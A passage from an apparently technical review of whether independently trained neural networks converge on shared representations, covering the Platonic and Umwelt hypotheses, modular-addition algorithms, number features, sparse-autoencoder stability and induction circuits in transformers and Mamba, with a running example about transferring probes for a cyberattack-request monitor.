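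The starting assumption of the zippering theorems is also doubtful, because language models with different tokenizers don't produce the same kind of output, and models with the same tokenizer still predict different words. The available measurements support a looser resemblance. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of several dozen open models by Wolfram and Schein, in which layers at similar relative depths had similar activation geometry. They also cite an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, in which language models with different architectures had similar representations overall but different individual neurons. So contravariance is a plausible reason to expect independently trained language models to hold much of the same information in related forms. The stronger conclusion, that their units match, has little support so far.

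### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Contravariance is about two solutions to the same task. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the bolder Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they converge on a single representation of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, the shadows correspond to the images and text that networks learn from.

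The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* explains the theoretical argument, which starts from how often things occur together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this with chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If guitars appear in 4% of scenes, stages in 5% and both in 2%, the two appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Some training methods teach a network to distinguish related pairs from unrelated ones. In theory, the similarities between the vectors it learns approximate PMI, up to a constant. If photographs and captions both record everything in a scene, the PMI is the same in both, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same pattern of similarities.

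Captions leave things out. Suppose people who describe a guitarist on a stage mention the stage only a quarter of the time, because it seems obvious, but always mention the stage when describing anything else on it. The PMI between guitars and stages in the captions falls to about 1.3. A language model that learned the captions perfectly would represent the two as less closely related than a vision model would.

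Huh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and measured what share the two models had in common. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

### What later measurements found

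Two teams have since re-measured this result. Gröger and colleagues applied their correction for chance similarity to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between a standard global similarity score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for agreement about nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are, and regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

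Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement about neighbours is very fine-grained. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicles, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the photograph's nearest neighbours in a vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model might be captions about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement between vision and language models about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and agreement about the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Those figures are still well above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 on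 the larger collections.

Agreement between vision and language models remained stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. The original experiment used about the same proportion, 10 out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the agreement in that experiment, and the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction, reflected broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models.

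The trend with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models didn't continue the older models' rise in agreement. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it describes a limit today's models haven't reached. Koepke and colleagues compared the newer language models with existing vision models, and leave open what would happen if both improved together. Huh and colleagues had also anticipated that incomplete captions would limit agreement. The reply is fair, but a hypothesis about a limit is little help in predicting whether the next model will have a particular feature. The broad categories are better evidence for that purpose, because models that learned from quite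 different data seem to share them.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different explanation for the same similarities. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that a system's representations depend on its senses, goals, resources and surroundings. On this view, two systems should have similar representations only where these constraints overlap, and neither system's representations have to be closer to the truth.

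Their evidence is that many differences are systematic, whereas the Platonic hypothesis seems to treat differences as errors that more data and capacity would remove. Migratory birds can detect the Earth's magnetic field, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three. People who have learned to read develop a brain region specialised for words. Most image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. On the agreement between vision and language models, Bosch and colleagues point out that people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose the categories, so both kinds of model learned about the world as humans see it.

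The animal examples don't settle the question. A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can say that a shrimp, with its small brain and limited senses, is nowhere near the limit at which representations should converge. Bosch and colleagues doubt that more capacity would give a bee human representations, but they accept that the question is open and that some features, such as the presence of solid obstacles, may be universal. A bigger problem is that the Umwelt hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact, by attributing similarities to shared constraints and differences to separate ones. It becomes testable when researchers name the constraints in advance. Bosch and colleagues suggest training models on data much further from human experience, such as smells or echolocation. If those models still matched the ones trained on photographs and text, that would favour the Platonic view.

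The two hypotheses make similar predictions for language models, since nearly all language models learn from human text. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families and found that their similarity scores for captions within one category had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Either hypothesis could explain this, and so could the overlap in the models' training data. The disagreement between the hypotheses would matter more when applying a finding from a language model to a protein model or a robot.

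### Modular addition as a test case

Researchers can count solutions more easily when they understand the task completely. One such task is modular addition, which wraps around as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Small networks can learn it perfectly, and researchers can check every possible pair of inputs.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did it. The network placed each number on a circle and added the angles. With 12 numbers spaced 30° apart, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The network used several circles at once, each with a different frequency $f$, so that the number $a$ has the coordinates

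$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi f a}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi f a}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the modulus. Researchers now call this algorithm the clock.

The same year, Zhong and colleagues reported a second algorithm, the pizza, in transformers whose attention they had fixed to weight all tokens equally. The pizza adds the two points as vectors instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the result points to 210°. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it points to 30°, the opposite end of the same diameter. The diameter therefore determines the answer, 2. If the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 4 and 10, the vectors cancel out and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Some networks seemed to contain both clocks and pizzas. If so, even a simple task had two solutions, and a small change to the architecture affected which one a network learned.

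Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the question to other groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two operations, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the single operation that has the same effect as both together. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks do this in three steps:

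1. Convert each operation into a matrix, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply the matrices.
3. Score each possible answer $c$ by $\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(2\pi f(a+b-c)/n)$. Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and a network can use any combination of them. Networks with different architectures all seemed to follow the three steps, but which sets they learned, how many, and in what order varied from seed to seed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which models share principles, and against strong universality, in which they share features and circuits.

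The two levels have very different values of $p$. With a modulus of 113, there are 56 possible frequencies, and networks like Nanda and colleagues' use between three and eight. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five. If all were equally likely, two independent networks that used five frequencies each would almost never choose the same ones, even though both would almost certainly use circles. Five shared frequencies would therefore be very strong evidence that two networks have a common ancestor, but shared circles are no evidence of this.

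### One algorithm or several

The disagreement then grew. Stander and colleagues examined networks trained under the same conditions to combine reorderings. The networks seemed to sort the operations into overlapping subsets and use membership of those subsets to find the answer, and the researchers concluded that they did not multiply matrices. By 2024 the literature contained at least three algorithms for two closely related tasks.

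McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. Each frequency in the networks narrows down the answer in a similar way, though usually to a range of likely values instead of an exact list. Together, a few frequencies make one value clearly the most likely. They prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer from the others by a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern.

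McCracken and colleagues tested transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, over many seeds and settings. Their description of the solutions is abstract, but it excludes some. Networks with a single hidden layer and fixed codes for their inputs learned nearly all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies. When the researchers added a second layer or let the network learn its own input codes, the number dropped to a handful, and they don't know why. They also haven't tested most kinds of group, so their extension of the idea to all groups is a conjecture.

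Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went back to the original dispute. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's input is approximately

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{n} + \phi_L\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{n} + \phi_R\right)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, all the neurons with frequency $f$ depend on the inputs only through the sum of the two vectors, which is the pizza. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep the two positions separate, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

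Across 703 trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal in both the clock and the pizza architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and found the pizza's representation in it. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. The apparent counterexample to universality came largely from how researchers had described the networks.

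One architectural change did matter. When the researchers joined the two input vectors end to end instead of adding them, the network formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same class of solution because a linear projection turns the torus into the pizza's disc. But the projection merges inputs that are separate on the torus, so by Yamins and Nayebi's definition the two layers are not even weakly aligned. A direction found in one network may therefore fail to transfer to the other, even though both networks use circles.

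The circles themselves probably come from the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) starts from two rules of modular addition, that neither the order nor the grouping of the numbers affects the result. If a network's representation obeys both rules, and the numbers are points on a continuous loop, the network must represent them on a closed helix, a coil whose ends join up.

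### Signs of tight and loose constraint

A task is loosely constrained if a network could succeed by memorising the answers. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares a lookup table for modular addition, which stores separate scores for every pair of inputs, with a single rule that all pairs share. With a modulus of 59, the table has 201,898 independent quantities to set and the rule has 58, but both can give exactly the same outputs. Perfect performance on familiar inputs therefore can't distinguish them, but performance on pairs left out of training can, because the table has no entries for them. Language models constantly receive sentences they have never seen, which rules out pure lookup for most of what they do, but perhaps not for famous quotations or common facts.

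Researchers can also narrow a layer and measure accuracy. If accuracy falls right away, the task probably needs most of the layer's units, and $m/d$ is high. If they can remove half the units with little loss of accuracy, there is room for different solutions.

If options can be swapped without affecting performance, that suggests the task constrains the network only loosely at that level. When the modulus is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so the task doesn't favor any particular frequency. It doesn't favor any particular order of neurons in a layer either. Before predicting that a detail will recur, it helps to ask whether a different option would have worked as well. If so, $p$ is roughly one divided by the number of equally good options.

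A second working solution proves that a task allows more than one, whether it comes from another seed, another architecture or a researcher who built it by hand. Finding the same solution repeatedly is weaker evidence that it is the only one. Ten networks may match only because they shared a training recipe, and the match may disappear under a finer comparison, as it did when Koepke and colleagues searched a larger collection.

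For the cyberattack monitor, telling attacks from legitimate security work seems to allow relatively few solutions, because a few keywords can't separate them. But each developer decides which requests its model should help with, and two developers may decide differently. The safety team could reasonably expect a new model with similar training to separate clear attacks from clear defensive work. The team has much less reason to be confident about borderline requests, because the two developers may have set their models different tasks in those cases.

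## Repeating training with one factor changed

A feature that a task seems to force on any network may instead come from the tokenizer or from how often certain words appear in the training text. Researchers can test this by retraining the network with one factor changed, a version of the biologists' replay experiment. If the feature disappears, it depended on that factor, at least in that setting. If it remains, the other constraints were enough to produce it.

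It makes sense to vary the seed first, because this shows how much the result changes by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) treats a new seed as the smallest possible change, so the similarity between seeds gives a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes. However, a few seeds provide only weak evidence. If a feature appears in all $n$ runs, a one-sided 95% confidence interval for $p$, the probability that it appears in a new run, still extends down to $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.37 for three runs and 0.74 for ten.

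Other factors rarely change alone.

| Factor | What varying it can reveal | What tends to change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Whether the finding depends on luck | Starting weights and data order, unless researchers vary them separately |
| Data | Which patterns in the text produce the finding | How hard the text is to predict |
| Tokenizer | Whether the finding depends on how text is split | Vocabulary size and the length of each text in tokens |
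| Optimizer | Whether the finding depends on how training updates the weights | The best learning rate |
| Architecture | Whether the finding depends on how the network processes its input | Number of parameters and the best learning rate |

### Two kinds of number feature

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) varied all five factors to explain how language models represent numbers. Models trained on ordinary text develop features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues tested for these features in two ways, using the vectors $e(n)$ that a model stores for the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the tokenizer they used.

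The first test is a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary with a given period $T$. The power at that period is

$$P_T = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right) e(n) \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right) e(n) \Big\rVert^2\right)$$

where $N$ is 1,000 and the sums run over all the numbers. If one coordinate is high for every number ending in 0 and low for the rest, the power will peak at period 10. A peak that stands out from its neighbours is a Fourier spike.

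The second test is linear separability, meaning that a linear probe can read $n$ modulo $T$ from the vector. Modulo 10, that is the number's last digit. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A probe that gets the last digit right 55% of the time has a $\kappa$ of 50.

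Separability requires some power at period $T$ or its harmonics (shorter periods that divide $T$ evenly). That power is proportional to the variance between the average vectors of the classes. If it is zero, numbers ending in 3 have the same average as numbers ending in 7, and a probe that relies on differences between averages has nothing to use. But a spike isn't enough, because it doesn't indicate how widely the numbers in each class are spread around their average. Fu and colleagues prove this with vectors that have only one coordinate:

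$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

When $T = 10$, $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, and a probe can easily pick them out. If $B$ is 20 instead, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 lie at 3, 23 and 43, so the final digits run from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, which limits its accuracy to 10.9%. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because $B$ shifts the average of every class equally.

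### What produces each kind

Fu and colleagues trained several architectures, including the linear recurrent networks Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The models had up to about 320 million parameters. They also compared the Muon and AdamW optimizers. Every model developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the probes gave very different results.

| Architecture | $\kappa$ for mod 10, Muon | $\kappa$ for mod 10, AdamW |
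|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM | Not tested | About 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | Not tested | 39 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet a probe could not read the last digit from its vectors. Recurrence alone can't be assumed to explain this, because the LSTM also had about half as many parameters outside its token vectors and lacked the other models' normalization layers. When Fu and colleagues added only residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, $\kappa$ rose to 39 for mod 10 and 85 for mod 2, so the missing connections were at least part of the cause. "Architecture" covers many separate design choices, and comparing two named architectures cannot identify which one matters.

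Fu and colleagues then tested which patterns in the text matter by keeping the transformer and Muon the same and changing what the model could learn from.

| Change | $\kappa$ for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Text divided into segments with at most 8 numbers | 77.2 |
| Text divided into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Segments with at most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| Segments with only 1 number | 45.0 |
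| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between contexts | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled by its overall frequency | About 0 |

Swapping replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers from other documents, which kept the sequences realistic but broke their connection with the surrounding words. Resampling removed both the realistic sequences and that connection. The spikes remained after every one of these changes. They even appear without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

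The two kinds of feature therefore have different causes. How often each number appears in text is enough to produce spikes in the Fourier spectrum, so nearly any model of human text should have them. Separability depends on the words and other numbers that appear near each number, and on an architecture and optimizer that can use that context. If researchers had compared only Fourier spectra, they would have concluded that the LSTM and the transformer represent numbers the same way.

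Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the original and resampled models on addition, and the original learned much faster. This suggests that separable features are useful, although resampling also removed everything else the model could have learned about particular numbers.

In eight publicly available models, including two Mamba models, $\kappa$ for mod 10 was at least 99.4. The models ranged from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. The small controlled runs were less reliable for predicting what larger models lack. Probes for mod 3 stayed near chance in those runs but reached 99.8 in Llama-3-8B.

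### Addition and the tokenizer

Models can also acquire separable number features without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. To add 1,234 and 5,900, the model has to add the final groups, 234 and 900, which make 1,134, then write 134 and carry 1. The model therefore has to add modulo 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. With both optimizers, probes for those three moduli were nearly perfect.

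In the other version, every number and sum was below 1,000 and fitted in a single token, so no sum wrapped around. The features varied with the optimizer and the seed, and $\kappa$ stayed near chance. The model trained with AdamW could add unfamiliar pairs with one seed but not with the other.

Those two versions differ in more than the tokenizer, since there are only about 500,000 possible pairs of small numbers. In a better-controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model learned the features when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but learned neither spikes nor separable classes when most numbers were single tokens. Changing the tokenizer also changed how much training each token got, because a vocabulary with a token for every six-digit number is enormous and each token gets little training.

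The number base matters too. Models that learned six-digit addition in base 10 had perfect probes for mod 2, 5 and 10, and those that learned it in base 15 had perfect probes for mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, no probe did better than chance. Fu and colleagues explain this by the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 can't be split this way. This explanation fits all three results but is incomplete, because a sum modulo 16 also determines whether the number is odd or even, so one might have expected at least a mod-2 feature. Base 12, which splits into 3 and 4, and base 9, which doesn't split, would be good further tests.

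### Predicting a feature from the text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) predicted the shape of some features without training a large language model. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along an open curve. The paper traces both shapes to a symmetry in text. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the gap between them, so January and March are related in much the same way as April and June.

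Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word, and the dot products of these vectors approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose PMI is 1 between a season and itself, 0 between neighbouring seasons and −0.6 between opposite ones. If the seasons sit at quarter turns on a circle of radius 0.9, their dot products are 0.81, 0 and −0.81. So two coordinates per season are enough to approximate the whole pattern.

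With twelve months, the theory predicts a series of circles. Month $t$ goes around the $n$th circle $n$ times a year, at the angle $2\pi n t/12$. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with the gap between months, the size of each circle is approximately proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}}$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means that co-occurrence fades more slowly. With $\sigma = 1$, the first circle is nearly twice the size of the second, which is why a plot of the two main dimensions shows a simple ring. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings from Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

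Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May because it has other meanings). Words like "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to recover that order. So even if a feature survives when one pattern is removed from the data, that pattern may still be able to produce it. Researchers may need to remove several redundant patterns together.

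To predict whether a new model will have a circle of months, researchers can count words in its training text, or in similar text if the developer hasn't released the original. However, the theory covers only word embeddings, and large language models also adjust a word's representation to its context. Word embeddings also don't capture everything a language model learns from the same text. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, word2vec reached a $\kappa$ of only 29 for mod 10, compared with 85 for the transformer.

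### Neurons in models with different seeds

Gurnee and colleagues measured how often individual neurons recur when only the seed changes. They recorded neuron activations in five GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens, found each neuron's highest correlation with a neuron in every other model, and subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if this difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other models. By this standard, 1.2% to 1.3% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, and 4.2% were universal in GPT-2 small. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text.

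Neurons may appear less universal in larger models only because the subtracted baseline rises with model size, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out. The cut-off of 0.5 is also arbitrary. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 5.7% of neurons in GPT-2 small met it late in training, while 11.3% met a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% met one of 0.6.

Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little. This is surprising because the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and the result needs replication.

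Models trained with different seeds may hold the same information in different combinations of neurons, so the low percentages don't mean that the models represent mostly different things.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

SAEs are supposed to find those combinations, but the features an SAE finds depend on its own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's seed, so any difference in features had to come from the SAE. They counted a feature as shared if its vectors in the two SAEs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in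 none of the others, and some of those features had good explanations.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but matched only 2% of the latter's features. With 50 million tokens, it matched 29%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

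Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, and most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

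The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same subspace in every SAE. If a feature fails to recur, it is therefore worth comparing subspaces before concluding that the second model lacks the information.

Researchers can use a feature's reappearance rate to judge how strongly its absence from another model's SAE suggests that the model lacks it. Suppose a feature appears in 40% of SAEs trained on the same model. If a second model represents it equally well, a single SAE will miss it 60% of the time, but five independent SAEs will all miss it only about 8% of the time. Consistency does not prove correctness, though. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cautions that agreement between runs with different seeds is desirable but matters less than whether a method faithfully describes the network's computation.

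### Circuits across training and scale

Most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single checkpoint, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) instead followed four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was indirect-object identification, in which the model must choose the right name to finish a sentence.

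In Pythia-160M, one of the attention heads that copied the name began doing so after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the steps of the computation stayed the same. Larger models used similar steps but also had heads that detect repeated names, which the Pythia-160M circuit lacked. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent cases, because each builds on the weights of the one before. The models of different sizes are better evidence of convergence, but they share training data and a training recipe. Tigges and colleagues also caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

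*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the comparison on this task to six models from four families (GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). It looks for small subspaces that carry the computation and measures how well combinations of activations in one model's subspace correlate with those in another's. Once the variation explained by the task's variables and the sentence template was removed, the strongest correlation averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled, so the models share more than the answer. However, a single direction that predicted the answer almost perfectly did not reliably control it.

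Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, separated convergence from inheritance in a single experiment. They trained a small transformer, the donor, on English text. They then replaced its token vectors, output layer and tokenizer, and trained it further on different English text with three seeds. For comparison, three other runs started from the same random weights in the body of the network, with no donor training.

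All the runs developed induction heads, which continue repeated text, so convergence explains why the models have them. The runs without a donor had no induction head in the same position, out of 144 possible positions. With the donor, the average overlap between runs was 0.83, where 1 means identical positions, so inheritance explains why the heads are in the same place.

Fittschen and colleagues confirmed the circuit's role by transplanting it into a random network. Early in training, the donor's first layer and six of its heads gave that network 79% of the benefit of the whole donor. The same layer with six random heads gave 37%. A hand-built circuit that copied none of the donor's weights gave the full benefit.

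The time at which induction heads appear depends partly on training settings. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the number of weight updates $U$ before they appear to the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$:

$$U = e^{13.54}\, B^{-0.47}\, C^{-0.59}$$

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the context length reduces it by about a third. The results varied little across three seeds. All the Pythia models used the same batch size, so their shared training recipe may explain much of the similar timing that Trott and Tigges et al. observed.

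### When retraining is too expensive

Small models can substitute for large ones and take less compute to train. Each of the longer runs by Fittschen and colleagues took about 40 minutes on a single GPU, and the whole study took about 250 GPU-hours. Researchers should train several sizes and look for a trend before applying the result to a much larger model. They should also be cautious when a small model lacks a feature, such as the mod-3 feature missing from Fu and colleagues' small runs.

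Sometimes researchers can use training runs that already exist. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, used nine public seeds of Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints. The starting weights of such models are worth checking, since Tang and colleagues found three models in the same collection whose starting weights did not differ.

If even a few extra runs take a lot of compute, they should go to the result that matters most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports experiments on 3-billion-parameter models trained on about a trillion tokens, with one run for most settings and three seeds for the setting its conclusions relied on most. The main benefit held up, but a smaller improvement in recalling text word for word appeared in only two of the three seeds.

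Researchers can also start from an existing checkpoint and repeat only the last stage of training. This can show what fine-tuning contributes, but not whether another base model would have had the feature.

The team with the cyberattack monitor could try this on a small open model. They would fine-tune several copies on requests for attacks and for legitimate security work, with refusals for the attacks and helpful answers for the rest. They would fine-tune several other copies on the same requests with helpful answers to all of them. If new probes distinguished attacks from legitimate work equally well in both groups, and in the model before fine-tuning, refusal training would not be necessary for the distinction. If the probes worked well only in the first group, the team would need to know how the developer of the new model trained it to handle such requests.

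## Comparing distant architectures and training objectives

Retraining a model with one factor changed tests whether a finding holds after a small change. Looking for the finding in a model that processes text quite differently is a harder test. All transformers use attention to retrieve earlier text, so a finding that recurs in ten of them may depend on attention. If it also recurs in Mamba, which has no attention heads, it doesn't require attention.

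Suppose we think a feature is equally likely to come from attention or from the structure of text. Another transformer should have the feature in either case, so finding it there doesn't help us tell which explanation is right. Mamba has no attention. If it would have the feature with probability 0.9 if the feature comes from text, and 0.05 if it comes from attention, then finding the feature in Mamba makes text 18 times as likely as attention to be the source.

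Shared training data can still explain a match between distant architectures. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia and Mamba models trained on the same dataset, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. Their similarities may come from how language works in general, or from something peculiar to the Pile or the tokenizer. The models also share design choices such as residual connections, which had a large effect on the number features in Fu and colleagues' LSTMs. The shared data does make differences between Pythia and Mamba easier to interpret, because the training text can't be the cause.

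### The induction circuit in Mamba

In the "Mr Dursley ... Mr D" example, the name is split into "D", "urs" and "ley". A transformer marks "urs" as following "D", and when it reaches the second "D", a later attention head attends to the token with that mark. This is possible because the transformer keeps a separate vector for every earlier token.

Mamba has no such record to search. Each layer instead updates a fixed-size state $h_i$ and computes an output $s_i$ from it:

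$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\,h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i), \qquad s_i = h_i\,(W_c c_i) + W_d c_i$$

$F_a$ controls how much of the old state to keep, and $F_b$ controls what to add. The term $W_c c_i$ works like a query that picks information out of the state. The input $c_i$ comes from a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the three before it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, traced the induction circuit in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and 24 layers. Applied to "Dursley", their account has three steps:

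1. At "ley", the convolution in layer 17 combines "D" and "urs", and the layer writes the pair into its state.
2. The state carries the pair forward through the rest of the text.
3. At the second "D", the layer queries the state and raises the probability of "urs".

To establish this, they ran the model on a repeated sequence, ran it again with the second token of the pair changed, and copied parts of the second run into the first. Copying the state from just before the repeat did the most damage in layer 17 and less in layer 20. Within layer 17, only the input one token after the pair mattered much. At that position, both members of the pair contributed through the convolution.

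The transformer stores the link at "urs", while Mamba stores it one token later, at "ley". Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif. They don't know why it forms, but they also saw signs of it in indirect-object identification.

The two circuits match on Trott's functional axis, since both link a token to the one before it and later use that link to continue repeated text. But Mamba does this with a convolution and a state within a single layer, while the transformer uses attention heads in two layers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative, and they traced the circuit in detail in only one small model.

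### Small models trained to recall

A researcher who looked for the link at "urs", where a transformer stores it, would conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit. Arora, Rathi and colleagues initially got this result in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025). They trained small models of seven architectures from scratch on associative recall. In this task, a model receives key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by one of the keys, "C", and has to output its value, "3".

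With 32 pairs per example, the best transformers gave the correct value a probability of 100%. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, reached 98.9%, and Mamba reached 90.3%. Hyena and H3 reached only about 30% and 2%.

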